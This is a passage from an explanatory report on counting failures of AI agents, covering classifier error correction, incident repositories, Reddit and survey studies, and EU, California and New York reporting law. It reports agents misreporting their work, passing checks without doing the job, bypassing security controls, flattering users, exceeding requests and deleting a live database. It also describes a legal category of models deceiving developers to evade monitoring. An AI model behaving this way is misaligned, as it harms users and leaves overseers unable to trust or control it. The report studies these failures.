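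But many users say nothing when an AI fails. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had AI models label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models labeled 62,557 conversations as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Most of the conversations were a single request and answer, after which an unhappy user could just leave. Among failures in longer conversations, the share without a clear sign was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the failures were still invisible, but these users had no chance to object to the new answers. The share of invisible failures may be lower for shopping agents, since users can notice a wrong parcel more easily than a wrong fact.

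Counting every interruption as a failure would produce false positives. When Claude classified the reasons people interrupted Claude Code, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other interruptions were unrelated to failure, including 7% where the user already had enough help and 5% where the user had changed their mind about the task.

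**Refunds and undo actions** reveal some mistakes that users never complain about. The maker can also use them to estimate how much a mistake cost. But people return shoes that an agent ordered correctly, and they don't bother to claim back $3. An email to the wrong person produces neither a refund nor an undo action. Users may also repair the damage somewhere the maker can't see. Tang and colleagues warn that their logs miss minor coding mistakes that programmers fixed themselves without telling the agent.

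In a **random human audit**, people read a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone complained. It is the only one of these methods that doesn't depend on a user or a classifier noticing something first. It is also slow, because if 4 orders in 1,000 go wrong, an auditor who reads 500 sessions can expect to find two.

Auditors also miss defects, so an audit by a single reader probably gives too low a count. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), two people independently read the same 80 conversations with a food-ordering agent. One found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Of the 8 conversations they disagreed on, 7 had real defects that one reader had missed.

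**AI classifiers** can read every session and are more flexible than keyword searches. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) looked for agents that refused to do a task. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently. An AI classifier gave the right label for 99% of the 400 samples checked. Refusals are relatively easy to detect, though, because the evidence is in the agent's own text.

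The food-ordering agent's built-in AI judge did much worse. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems and the judge caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the judge passed every conversation. These were generated test conversations with more complicated orders than usual, so the judge might do better on ordinary ones.

The judge had flagged many of the problems. It recorded a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, but the judge's form had only three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. It also used that category for a test in which a user mentioned a dairy allergy just before confirming an order. None of the notes affected the final verdict, which depended only on crashes, missing replies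 and a few fixed rules. Adding the missing categories and connecting them to the verdict would be an easy first step.

Classifiers also raise false alarms. Tang and colleagues' first pass flagged 29,896 episodes, and a second AI pass rejected 46% of them. In some rejected cases, the classifier had flagged behaviour that didn't meet its standard of good behaviour, although the programmer hadn't objected. In others, it had attributed a problem to the agent that couldn't be confirmed from the log.

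### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier's *precision* is the share of flagged sessions that contain a failure. Its *recall* is the share of sessions containing a failure that are flagged.

precision = failures flagged ÷ all sessions flagged

recall = failures flagged ÷ all failures

The first equation gives failures flagged = all sessions flagged × precision. Dividing that by recall gives the total, including the failures that the classifier missed:

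corrected count = flagged × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a booking agent has 50,600 sessions in a month and the classifier flags 600. Staff read 200 of the flagged sessions, chosen at random, and confirm a failure in 150. Precision is 0.75, so about 450 of the 600 flagged sessions contain failures.

Staff can't estimate recall from those 200 sessions, because every failure the classifier missed is among the 50,000 unflagged sessions. They therefore read a random 1,000 of the unflagged sessions and find 6 failures, which suggests about 300 in all 50,000. Adding the estimated 450 failures among the flagged sessions gives a total of about 750, so recall is about 450 ÷ 750 = 0.6. The formula gives the same total, 600 × 0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 750. The classifier's raw count of 600 was about a fifth too low.

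The staff could have found the first month's total without the formula, by adding 450 and 300. But if the classifier flags 800 sessions the next month, the formula gives a corrected count of 1,000 without another audit, as long as precision and recall have stayed the same. The estimate is rough because it is based on only six missed failures. Another random 1,000 sessions could easily have contained 3 or 10, which would put the first month's total at 600 or 950.

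Precision can change even if the classifier doesn't. Suppose the agent improves and failures fall from 750 to 375. The classifier catches 225 of them and still raises about 150 false alarms, so it flags 375 sessions and its precision drops to 0.6. A maker who kept using 0.75 would calculate about 470 failures instead of 375 and underestimate the improvement.

The *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, a formula from epidemiology, avoids this by replacing precision with *specificity*, the share of sessions without a failure that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, real failures and false alarms:

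flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used this formula to estimate how many add-on packages for agents had security weaknesses. The classifier flagged 26.1% of packages. In a validation set of 200, it flagged 52 of the 63 packages with weaknesses and correctly passed 129 of the other 137, so recall was 82.5% and specificity 94.2%. The corrected estimate was 26.5%, almost the same, because missed packages and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

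Missed failures and false alarms won't cancel out when failures are rare. Suppose a classifier with the same recall and specificity reads 100,000 orders, of which 400 went wrong. It would catch 330 failures and wrongly flag about 5,800 good orders, so roughly 19 in 20 flags would be false. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false alarms dominate the error when the content being counted is rare. The maker of a fairly reliable agent should therefore improve the classifier's specificity before its recall.

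The audit's failure estimate has to represent all the unflagged sessions. Staff may want to read a larger share of the sessions with refunds, since failures are more common there, but they then have to estimate the failures in each group separately and add the two estimates. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 unflagged sessions had a refund. Staff read 500 of these and find 50 failures, then read 500 of the other 48,000 and find 1. The estimates are 200 failures in the first group and 96 in the second, for a total of 296. Treating the 1,000 sessions as one random sample would give an estimate of 2,550.

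Dubois and colleagues recommend that auditors not see the classifier's answers, and that the maker revalidate the classifier whenever its underlying model changes. An average rating can't replace this validation. Tang and colleagues' auditors gave the flags in 30 sessions an average completeness score of 1.77 out of 2, which is encouraging, but the score isn't a measure of recall and can't be used in the formula.

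No formula can correct a count of zero because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a check that flags nothing gives no information about how many failures there were. The classifier may even have stopped working. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI observer, built to catch an agent's silent failures, that had ten of its own during development. In one, the part meant to enforce its findings did nothing. A maker can guard against a broken classifier by regularly adding a few known failures to its input and checking that it flags them.

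## Gathering failures from users and public databases

People outside the company that makes an agent can't read its logs, so journalists, regulators and consumer groups have to work from public reports and what users say. These sources cover companies that publish nothing, and they sometimes include failures that no log would reveal. But nobody knows what share of all failures they contain, and they seldom include a count of successful tasks.

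### How the repositories collect entries

The AI Incident Database and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository both accept reports from anyone, and editors review each submission before publishing it. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project about the reputational risks of AI. Its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, accepts controversies as well as incidents, so an entry doesn't have to involve harm.

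Few people submit anything. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined both repositories as they stood in May 2024. Seven submitter names accounted for 70% of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents, and one of them was "Anonymous". The outlets that supplied the most articles were all American or British, led by the Guardian with 143. Of AIAAIC's 905 entries, 47% concerned the United States alone. Agarwal and Nene expect many incidents to go unreported because reporting is voluntary and unrewarded.

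The AI Incident Database has depended on the press from the start. Two researchers supplied a first list of links, and an assistant used them to choose search terms and then read the promising results on the first three pages of Google. The database therefore describes its contents as "public incidents". Its editors still rely mainly on media reports, legal allegations and other public disclosures (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). They often can't find out which version of a model was involved or how many people it harmed, and nobody can if the company has lost the relevant logs.

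Atherton and McGregor tell editors to start from a regulator's notice, a court filing or another primary document where one exists. Editors can use a user's social media post if it is the only direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Someone whose agent ordered the wrong shoes will rarely produce any such evidence. To label a system as an agent, editors need evidence that it carried out consequential actions in several steps, and the maker's use of the word "agent" isn't enough. A search by that label can therefore miss incidents that the press described too vaguely to meet this rule.

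The OECD's monitor doesn't yet take submissions from the public, although the OECD is developing a way to accept them. It gets its events from Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day. About 1,000 events a day mention AI. The OECD's language models keep about 10 of these a day as incidents or hazards according to one OECD figure, and about 30 according to another. The OECD accepts that these are probably only a subset of what happens worldwide. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* therefore groups the stories into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes.

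Other collections, such as the Agent Incident Registry, focus on agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

### What went wrong in 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC to study what goes wrong between people and agents. On 17 June 2026, the two repositories held 3,754 records, with 1,505 in the AI Incident Database and 2,249 in AIAAIC. The team searched them for the names of 98 agent products, for the tag "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

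They then read the news stories behind all 950 and excluded 255. In 135 of these the system wasn't an agent, in 52 it hadn't caused any actual failure or harm, and in 68 the problem lay elsewhere, for example in a company's use of training data. That left 695 incidents.

Their definition of an agent is wider than this report's and includes companion chatbots and Alexa speakers. They classed 453 incidents as low autonomy, meaning a person was involved in each action the system took. The other 242 were high autonomy, meaning the system acted on its own between check-ins. Most failures of shopping and booking agents would belong in the high-autonomy group.

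The team sorted the incidents into 12 failure modes. One incident can involve several modes, so the counts add up to more than 695.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear agent role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| During the work | Unclear provenance | Users can't tell where information came from or whether a person checked it | 184 | 40 |
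| During the work | Limited visibility | Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| During the work | Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 45 | 36 |
| During the work | Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user asked for | 170 | 91 |
| After an error | Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
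| After an error | No timely intervention | People can see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| After an error | Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop the agent or take over, without success | 25 | 17 |
| After an error | No effective repair | The people affected can't undo the result or put it right | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | The agent gradually departs from its role or from what the user wants | 43 | 13 |
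| Over time | Overextension of delegated authority | Permission that the user gave for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to depend on the agent for emotional support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but they took different forms. In a low-autonomy boundary violation, a student asked an image tool to make her headshot look more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. In a high-autonomy one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Boundary violations appear in 38% of the incidents at each level. "No timely intervention" differs most between the levels, appearing in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. In one of the high-autonomy cases, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and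 its backups in about nine seconds.

Every failure mode occurred in both groups, which is less surprising than it sounds because Wang and colleagues built the categories from this same collection, two-thirds of which was low autonomy. They acknowledge that someone who started from autonomous agents might have divided the failures differently. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of the counts.

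The egg incident shows how a failure can get into a repository. The loss was trivial, but the story became public because the customer was a journalist. If Operator made the same mistake for a thousand other people, most of them probably complained only to a friend or not at all.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Wang and colleagues tested their search by reading a random 280 of the 2,775 records that it had passed over. They found 23 incidents that should have been included, or 8.2%. If the same share holds for all the records the search passed over, the number it missed is

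23 ÷ 280 × 2,775 ≈ 228

The repositories would then contain about 923 suitable entries, of which the search found about three-quarters. The estimate uses the same method as reading a random sample of the sessions that a classifier left unflagged. It is rough, because another sample of 280 could plausibly have contained 15 or 33 missed incidents, which would give a total of about 150 or 330 missed incidents instead of 228. Some of the 228 may also be the same event recorded in both repositories. All 23 missed incidents in the sample fitted the existing failure modes, so the gaps in the search affect the count more than the list of failure modes.

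The 228 are all in at least one repository. Estimating how many incidents are in neither requires a different method, *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist nets 20 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she nets 16 fish and finds that 6 have marks. If marked fish are 6 in 16 of the second catch, they are probably about 6 in 16 of the whole lake, so the lake holds about

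20 × 16 ÷ 6 ≈ 53 fish

Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two repositories, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found six in both. They gave these figures only to show that one repository wouldn't be enough, but the same figures can be used to estimate the total number of such incidents. Multiplying 20 by 16 and dividing by the six shared incidents gives about 53. The two repositories have 30 between them, so more than two-fifths would be missing from both.

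The method assumes that being in one catch doesn't affect a fish's chance of being in the other. This isn't true of the repositories, because they rely on the same news sources. An incident that the Guardian covers is likely to end up in both, while one that no journalist hears about is likely to end up in neither. AIAAIC had also submitted 25 incidents directly to the AI Incident Database by May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. The shared sources and direct submissions increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate.

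Suppose there were 200 incidents and newspapers covered 40 of them. Each repository picks up a random half of the 40, so each has 20 and they share 10. The formula gives 20 × 20 ÷ 10 = 40, which is correct for the incidents that newspapers covered but leaves out the other 160.

Other problems can make the estimate too high. Each repository writes its own titles, so an incident in both could have "agent" in only one title, and the match would be missed. The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of records. In the main search, Wang and colleagues found only 29 duplicates among 979 records. The formula then gives more than 7,000 incidents, over seven times as many as the search found, whereas the estimate from titles was less than twice the number found. Chance also matters a lot when the title comparison has only six matches. Four matches would have given an estimate of 80 incidents,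 and nine would have given 36.

So we can conclude little from the figure of 53 except that the two repositories together are incomplete. Capture-recapture would work better with two sources that gather failures in unrelated ways, such as a maker's refund records and a survey of randomly chosen customers.

### What users report on Reddit

Users can report failures online even when no journalist covers them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. Several of the largest communities were about coding, since the team found that those for other uses, such as writing and office work, were tiny and mostly inactive.

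The team looked for *delegation failures*, in which an agent carries out a task differently from how the user expected. They excluded general complaints, service outages and tasks that were too hard for the agent, such as a coding problem it couldn't solve, so their count omits some events that are failures under this report's definition.

They built their first list of categories from 120 posts that described failures. A language model then searched larger samples for failures that didn't fit the list, which led to six more categories, for a total of 23. A classifier based on GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The table describes each category in plain words and gives its share of those failures.

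| Group | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); using far more resources than the task needs (9.1%); stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction (13.0%); departing from the agreed plan (11.5%); making an unsuitable plan (1.8%); failing to adapt when circumstances change (0.5%) |
| False accounts | 17.3% | Misreporting what it did (10.3%), the state of files or systems (3.2%), its own tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
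| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Working outside the task (7.5%); not asking before a consequential action (4.2%); bypassing a security control (1.3%); asking when it should have gone ahead (1.2%); acting outside its role (0.8%); delegating too much to other agents (0.6%) |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%); agreeing with the user against the evidence (1.4%); flattery or excessive apology (1.3%); rating its own work too highly (0.5%) |
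| Exposing information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 1.9% | A single category |

The six largest categories account for two-thirds of the failures. In one report from the largest category, a user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Researchers have no agreed name for this failure, so anyone searching for examples has to try several terms. Mittal and colleagues found it under "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" and "agent loops".

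The classifier probably missed many posts that describe failures. Its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.66, but the recall figure is less reliable than it looks, because the team drew 70 of its 95 test posts from those the classifier had already flagged. Only the other 25 were random. If around 3% of posts describe a failure, 25 random posts will contain about one, so the test could hardly detect failures that the classifier had missed. Correcting the total with the formula from the last section would therefore make it seem more accurate than it is.

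Dividing 4,367 by 163,487 gives 2.7%, but this isn't a failure rate, because the denominator counts posts rather than tasks. About 4.4% of the posts in a community for Claude users described a failure, compared with 1.2% in LocalLLaMA, a community for people who run models on their own computers. LocalLLaMA's members may just spend more of their time discussing other things, so the difference doesn't show that Claude fails nearly four times as often.

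Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures over the 18 months, while the share involving stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents got better at following instructions, so users gave them longer tasks, in which wasted time and money are easier to notice. That may be right, but the share of instruction and plan failures would also have fallen if agents had ignored instructions as often as before and users had reported more failures of other kinds.

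### What users remember and what they have experienced

To find out how common the failures were, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents in July and August 2026. They first asked each person to describe a time when an agent failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 people described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories.

Each person then read about five of the categories, with a short scenario based on Reddit posts for each, and said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. At least one person recognised each category, including the nine that nobody had recalled unaided.

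Neither unaided recall nor frequency on Reddit indicated which failures people had experienced. The team measured this with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two lists rank everything in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It was −0.06 between experience and unaided recall, and 0.03 between experience and frequency on Reddit. The differences were large in some individual categories.

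| Failure | People who had experienced it | Share of failures on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 15 of 17 | 1.4% |
| Flattery or excessive apology | 13 of 16 | 1.3% |
| Overconfidence | 13 of 17 | 3.6% |
| Running on without progress | 11 of 17 | 15.4% |
| Bypassing a security control | 5 of 17 | 1.3% |
| Passing a check without doing the job | 4 of 17 | 1.9% |
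| Exposing information | 1 of 14 | 2.5% |

Nobody mentioned flattery when asked to recall a failure, although 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it. Presumably it is too ordinary to remember or post about. A developer who set priorities by counting complaints would rank flattery near the bottom. That might be the right priority, but it would be wrong to conclude that flattery is rare.

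The survey isn't a precise measure of experience either. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and with 23 categories the results can rule out a strong relation but not a moderate one. Nearly half the participants worked in software engineering. Participants also reported whether a failure had ever happened to them, not how often, so a failure that everyone had experienced once would score higher than one that half of them experienced every day.

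Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, both on a scale from 1 to 5. They generally rated the more serious failures as harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). Bypassing a security control got the highest seriousness rating, 4.24. The failures participants expected to have trouble noticing included this one and taking a consequential action without asking.

This is a serious problem for anyone relying on user reports, because users are least likely to report the failures that matter most. The survey has the same weakness, since people can't report failures they never noticed. More people tended to report experiencing the categories they thought were easier to notice (ρ = 0.46). The true share of people whose agent had bypassed a security control may well be higher than 5 in 17.

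These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and about half came from people who hadn't experienced the failure in question. They also don't measure very well how much extra work a failure causes. One participant threw away everything the agent had changed and redid the work by hand, but rated the failure only slightly serious.

### Using reports without a denominator

A maker can use the 12 failure modes and the 23 categories to check whether its own logs and classifiers would reveal each kind of failure. This check would have shown that the food-ordering agent's AI judge had nowhere to record a problem with the cart.

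Public reports can also reveal harm to people who don't use the agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while trying out a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That member had no connection with the agent or its user, and so wouldn't appear among the maker's dissatisfied customers. A single well-documented case is enough to show that the failure can happen.

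A maker can also use public complaints to check its own failure count. Suppose 40 people complain online about a shopping agent in one month, with enough detail for the maker to find each order. If the maker had already recorded 24 of these failures, it is catching 60% of the ones that become public. It is probably catching a smaller share of the rest, because they include failures that nobody noticed.

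A repository's total isn't enough to calculate a failure rate, because it can rise with use or reporting even if AI systems fail no more often. Between May 2024 and June 2026, the AI Incident Database grew from 657 incidents to 1,505, and AIAAIC grew from 905 to 2,249, but this growth doesn't show that AI systems became less reliable.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain clearly what the database misses. A company's total can change without any new incident, because editors sometimes merge two entries for the same company.

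Even when the exposure is known from another source, calculating a failure rate requires knowing what share of failures is reported. Suppose a company announces that its agent completed 50 million tasks last year, and the repositories list 10 incidents involving it. Dividing the incidents by the tasks gives one failure in 5 million tasks. But if only one failure in 10,000 reaches a repository, the agent failed 100,000 times, or once in every 500 tasks. Nothing in the repositories would show which rate was closer to the truth.

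An outsider who needs a rate would do better to survey a random sample of the agent's users. Mittal and colleagues' results suggest that the survey should describe each kind of failure with a concrete example, since people recall so little without one. The outsider should ask how many times each failure happened in the past month and how many tasks the agent did in that month, then divide the number of failures by the number of tasks. The resulting rate will still leave out failures that users didn't notice.

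## Reporting incidents to authorities

A company rarely has to tell a government that its agent has failed. Reporting laws written for AI cover severe harm and apply only to sensitive uses of AI or to the most capable models. Most failures of shopping and email agents are therefore reported to customer service, a bank or a data-protection authority, if at all.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

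Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that developed it, to report *serious incidents*, but not near misses. A serious incident is one in which the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

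The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires it to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or probably did, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a *widespread infringement*, a breach of EU law that harms people's shared interests in several countries. A provider that is still missing facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

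The provider then has to investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives updating software and modifying log files as examples of such changes. A company that wants to fix a dangerous bug immediately may therefore have to notify the authorities first.

An agent is high-risk only if the Act's lists include what it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* mentions employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services, the administration of justice, and safety components of regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk, but one that buys groceries isn't.

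Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but for now it has almost no effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, those rules classify no system as high-risk. Even afterwards, the Act's high-risk rules won't cover a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

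The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it, the reports generally go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the AI Office also supervises AI systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines.

### The most capable models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty covers consumer agents more easily than Article 73 does, because it doesn't depend on what the agent is for.

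The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives companies that sign it 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for the other kinds of serious harm. The days are counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

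The first report describes the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company adds a root cause analysis later. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days. It may combine several similar incidents in one report, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

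Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview also states that the Commission can enforce the rules on these models from 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

A model supplier may not know what an agent built by another company has done, as the section on recording explained. The Code therefore asks signatories to tell users and those companies how to report incidents to the supplier. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. As a result, official reports have some of the same gaps as public reporting.

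### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
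- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making biological weapons or a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.

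New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar in scope to California's law but has a shorter deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers have 72 hours to report an incident, including one they reasonably believe has occurred. California gives them 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. According to AI Law Wiki, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought New York's law closer to California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips, so nobody has to report under it yet.

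New York's law also lets a developer's report describe the limits of what the developer knows if an unaffiliated company modified the model, according to a Hochul memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists the penalty for failing to report as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state can sue under the act, so a user whose agent caused harm can't use it to claim compensation.

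| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | National market surveillance authority or the AI Office | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Applies, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
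| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | In force and enforceable |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
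| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, including those they reasonably believe have occurred | State office within the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

China and South Korea also have reporting rules for general-purpose AI. China's rules, from August 2023, require companies to give users a way to report problems and to report illegal content to the government. Such content rules have little to do with errors in an agent's tasks, such as booking the wrong hotel.

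### Three failures under each law

Suppose an agent orders a €60 coffee machine instead of a kettle. The user returns it and, if the shop refuses a refund, asks the bank to reverse the payment. No AI law requires anyone to report the mistake. This is true even if the same bug affects thousands of customers in several countries, because the European Commission's draft guidance applies the two-day reporting deadline for widespread infringements only to events that are also serious incidents.

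A wrong order may become reportable if the goods hurt someone. The draft treats an illness that requires a hospital stay as serious harm to health. If an agent ordered a cake containing milk for a child with a milk allergy and the child had to stay in hospital, Article 73 still wouldn't apply, because a shopping agent isn't high-risk. But the provider of the underlying model might have to report the event under Article 55. If the agent made the same mistake in other orders and nobody was seriously harmed, the AI Office might not hear of them.

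Suppose an agent tidying a folder deletes a family's only copies of ten years of photographs. The agent isn't high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't apply. Under Article 55, reporting depends on whether the loss is serious harm to property. The draft guidance was written for Article 73, but it is the closest thing to an official test. Its criteria are whether the owner can restore the property, whether the loss affects anyone's quality of life, and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. The photographs can't be restored and their loss may distress the family, but they had no purchase price, and the draft leaves open whether digital files are property. A company could reasonably decide either way, so two companies' report counts might differ even if their agents caused the same number of these losses.

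Suppose a patient asks an agent to email her medical records to her new doctor, and it sends them to a stranger with a similar name. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, but the draft guidance limits reportable breaches to those that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale". A breach affecting one patient probably wouldn't meet that test. The Code of Practice's wording has no such limit, so a cautious signatory might report the error anyway.

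The more likely recipient is a data-protection authority. Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, generally requires the controller, whoever decides why and how to use the data, to report a personal data breach within 72 hours. If a clinic's agent had sent the records, the clinic would be the controller and would almost certainly have to report. Responsibility is less clear for a patient using her own agent, because the GDPR exempts private individuals' personal activities and the agent's maker may argue that it only followed her instructions. The deleted photographs could raise the same problem if the maker stored them, since the GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental destruction.

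None of the three failures meets the thresholds in California or New York.

| Failure | Article 73 | Article 55 and the Code | California and New York | Where it probably goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goods | No | No, unless they cause serious harm | No | Customer service, then a payment dispute |
| Deleted photographs | No | Arguable | No | Customer service, possibly a data-protection authority |
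| Medical records sent to a stranger | No | Arguable, more likely if many people are affected | No | Data-protection authority |

Article 73 will matter more for other kinds of agent. The draft's examples of reportable incidents include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The draft also covers harm from people relying on a system's output, such as a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient after reading a faulty analysis. The official reports will therefore mix incidents caused by a system's bad advice with incidents caused by its own actions.

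### How the rules affect the number of reports

The number of reports an authority receives depends heavily on how it collects them. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that systems are usually designed either for learning from mistakes or for holding companies accountable, but rarely for both, because people are less willing to describe their mistakes to someone who may fine them.

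Mandatory reporting produces many reports from companies that would otherwise have little reason to send them. By one estimate, medical device manufacturers with a legal duty to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. But these duties generally cover only severe harm, and companies exploit gaps in the wording. When some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, companies didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

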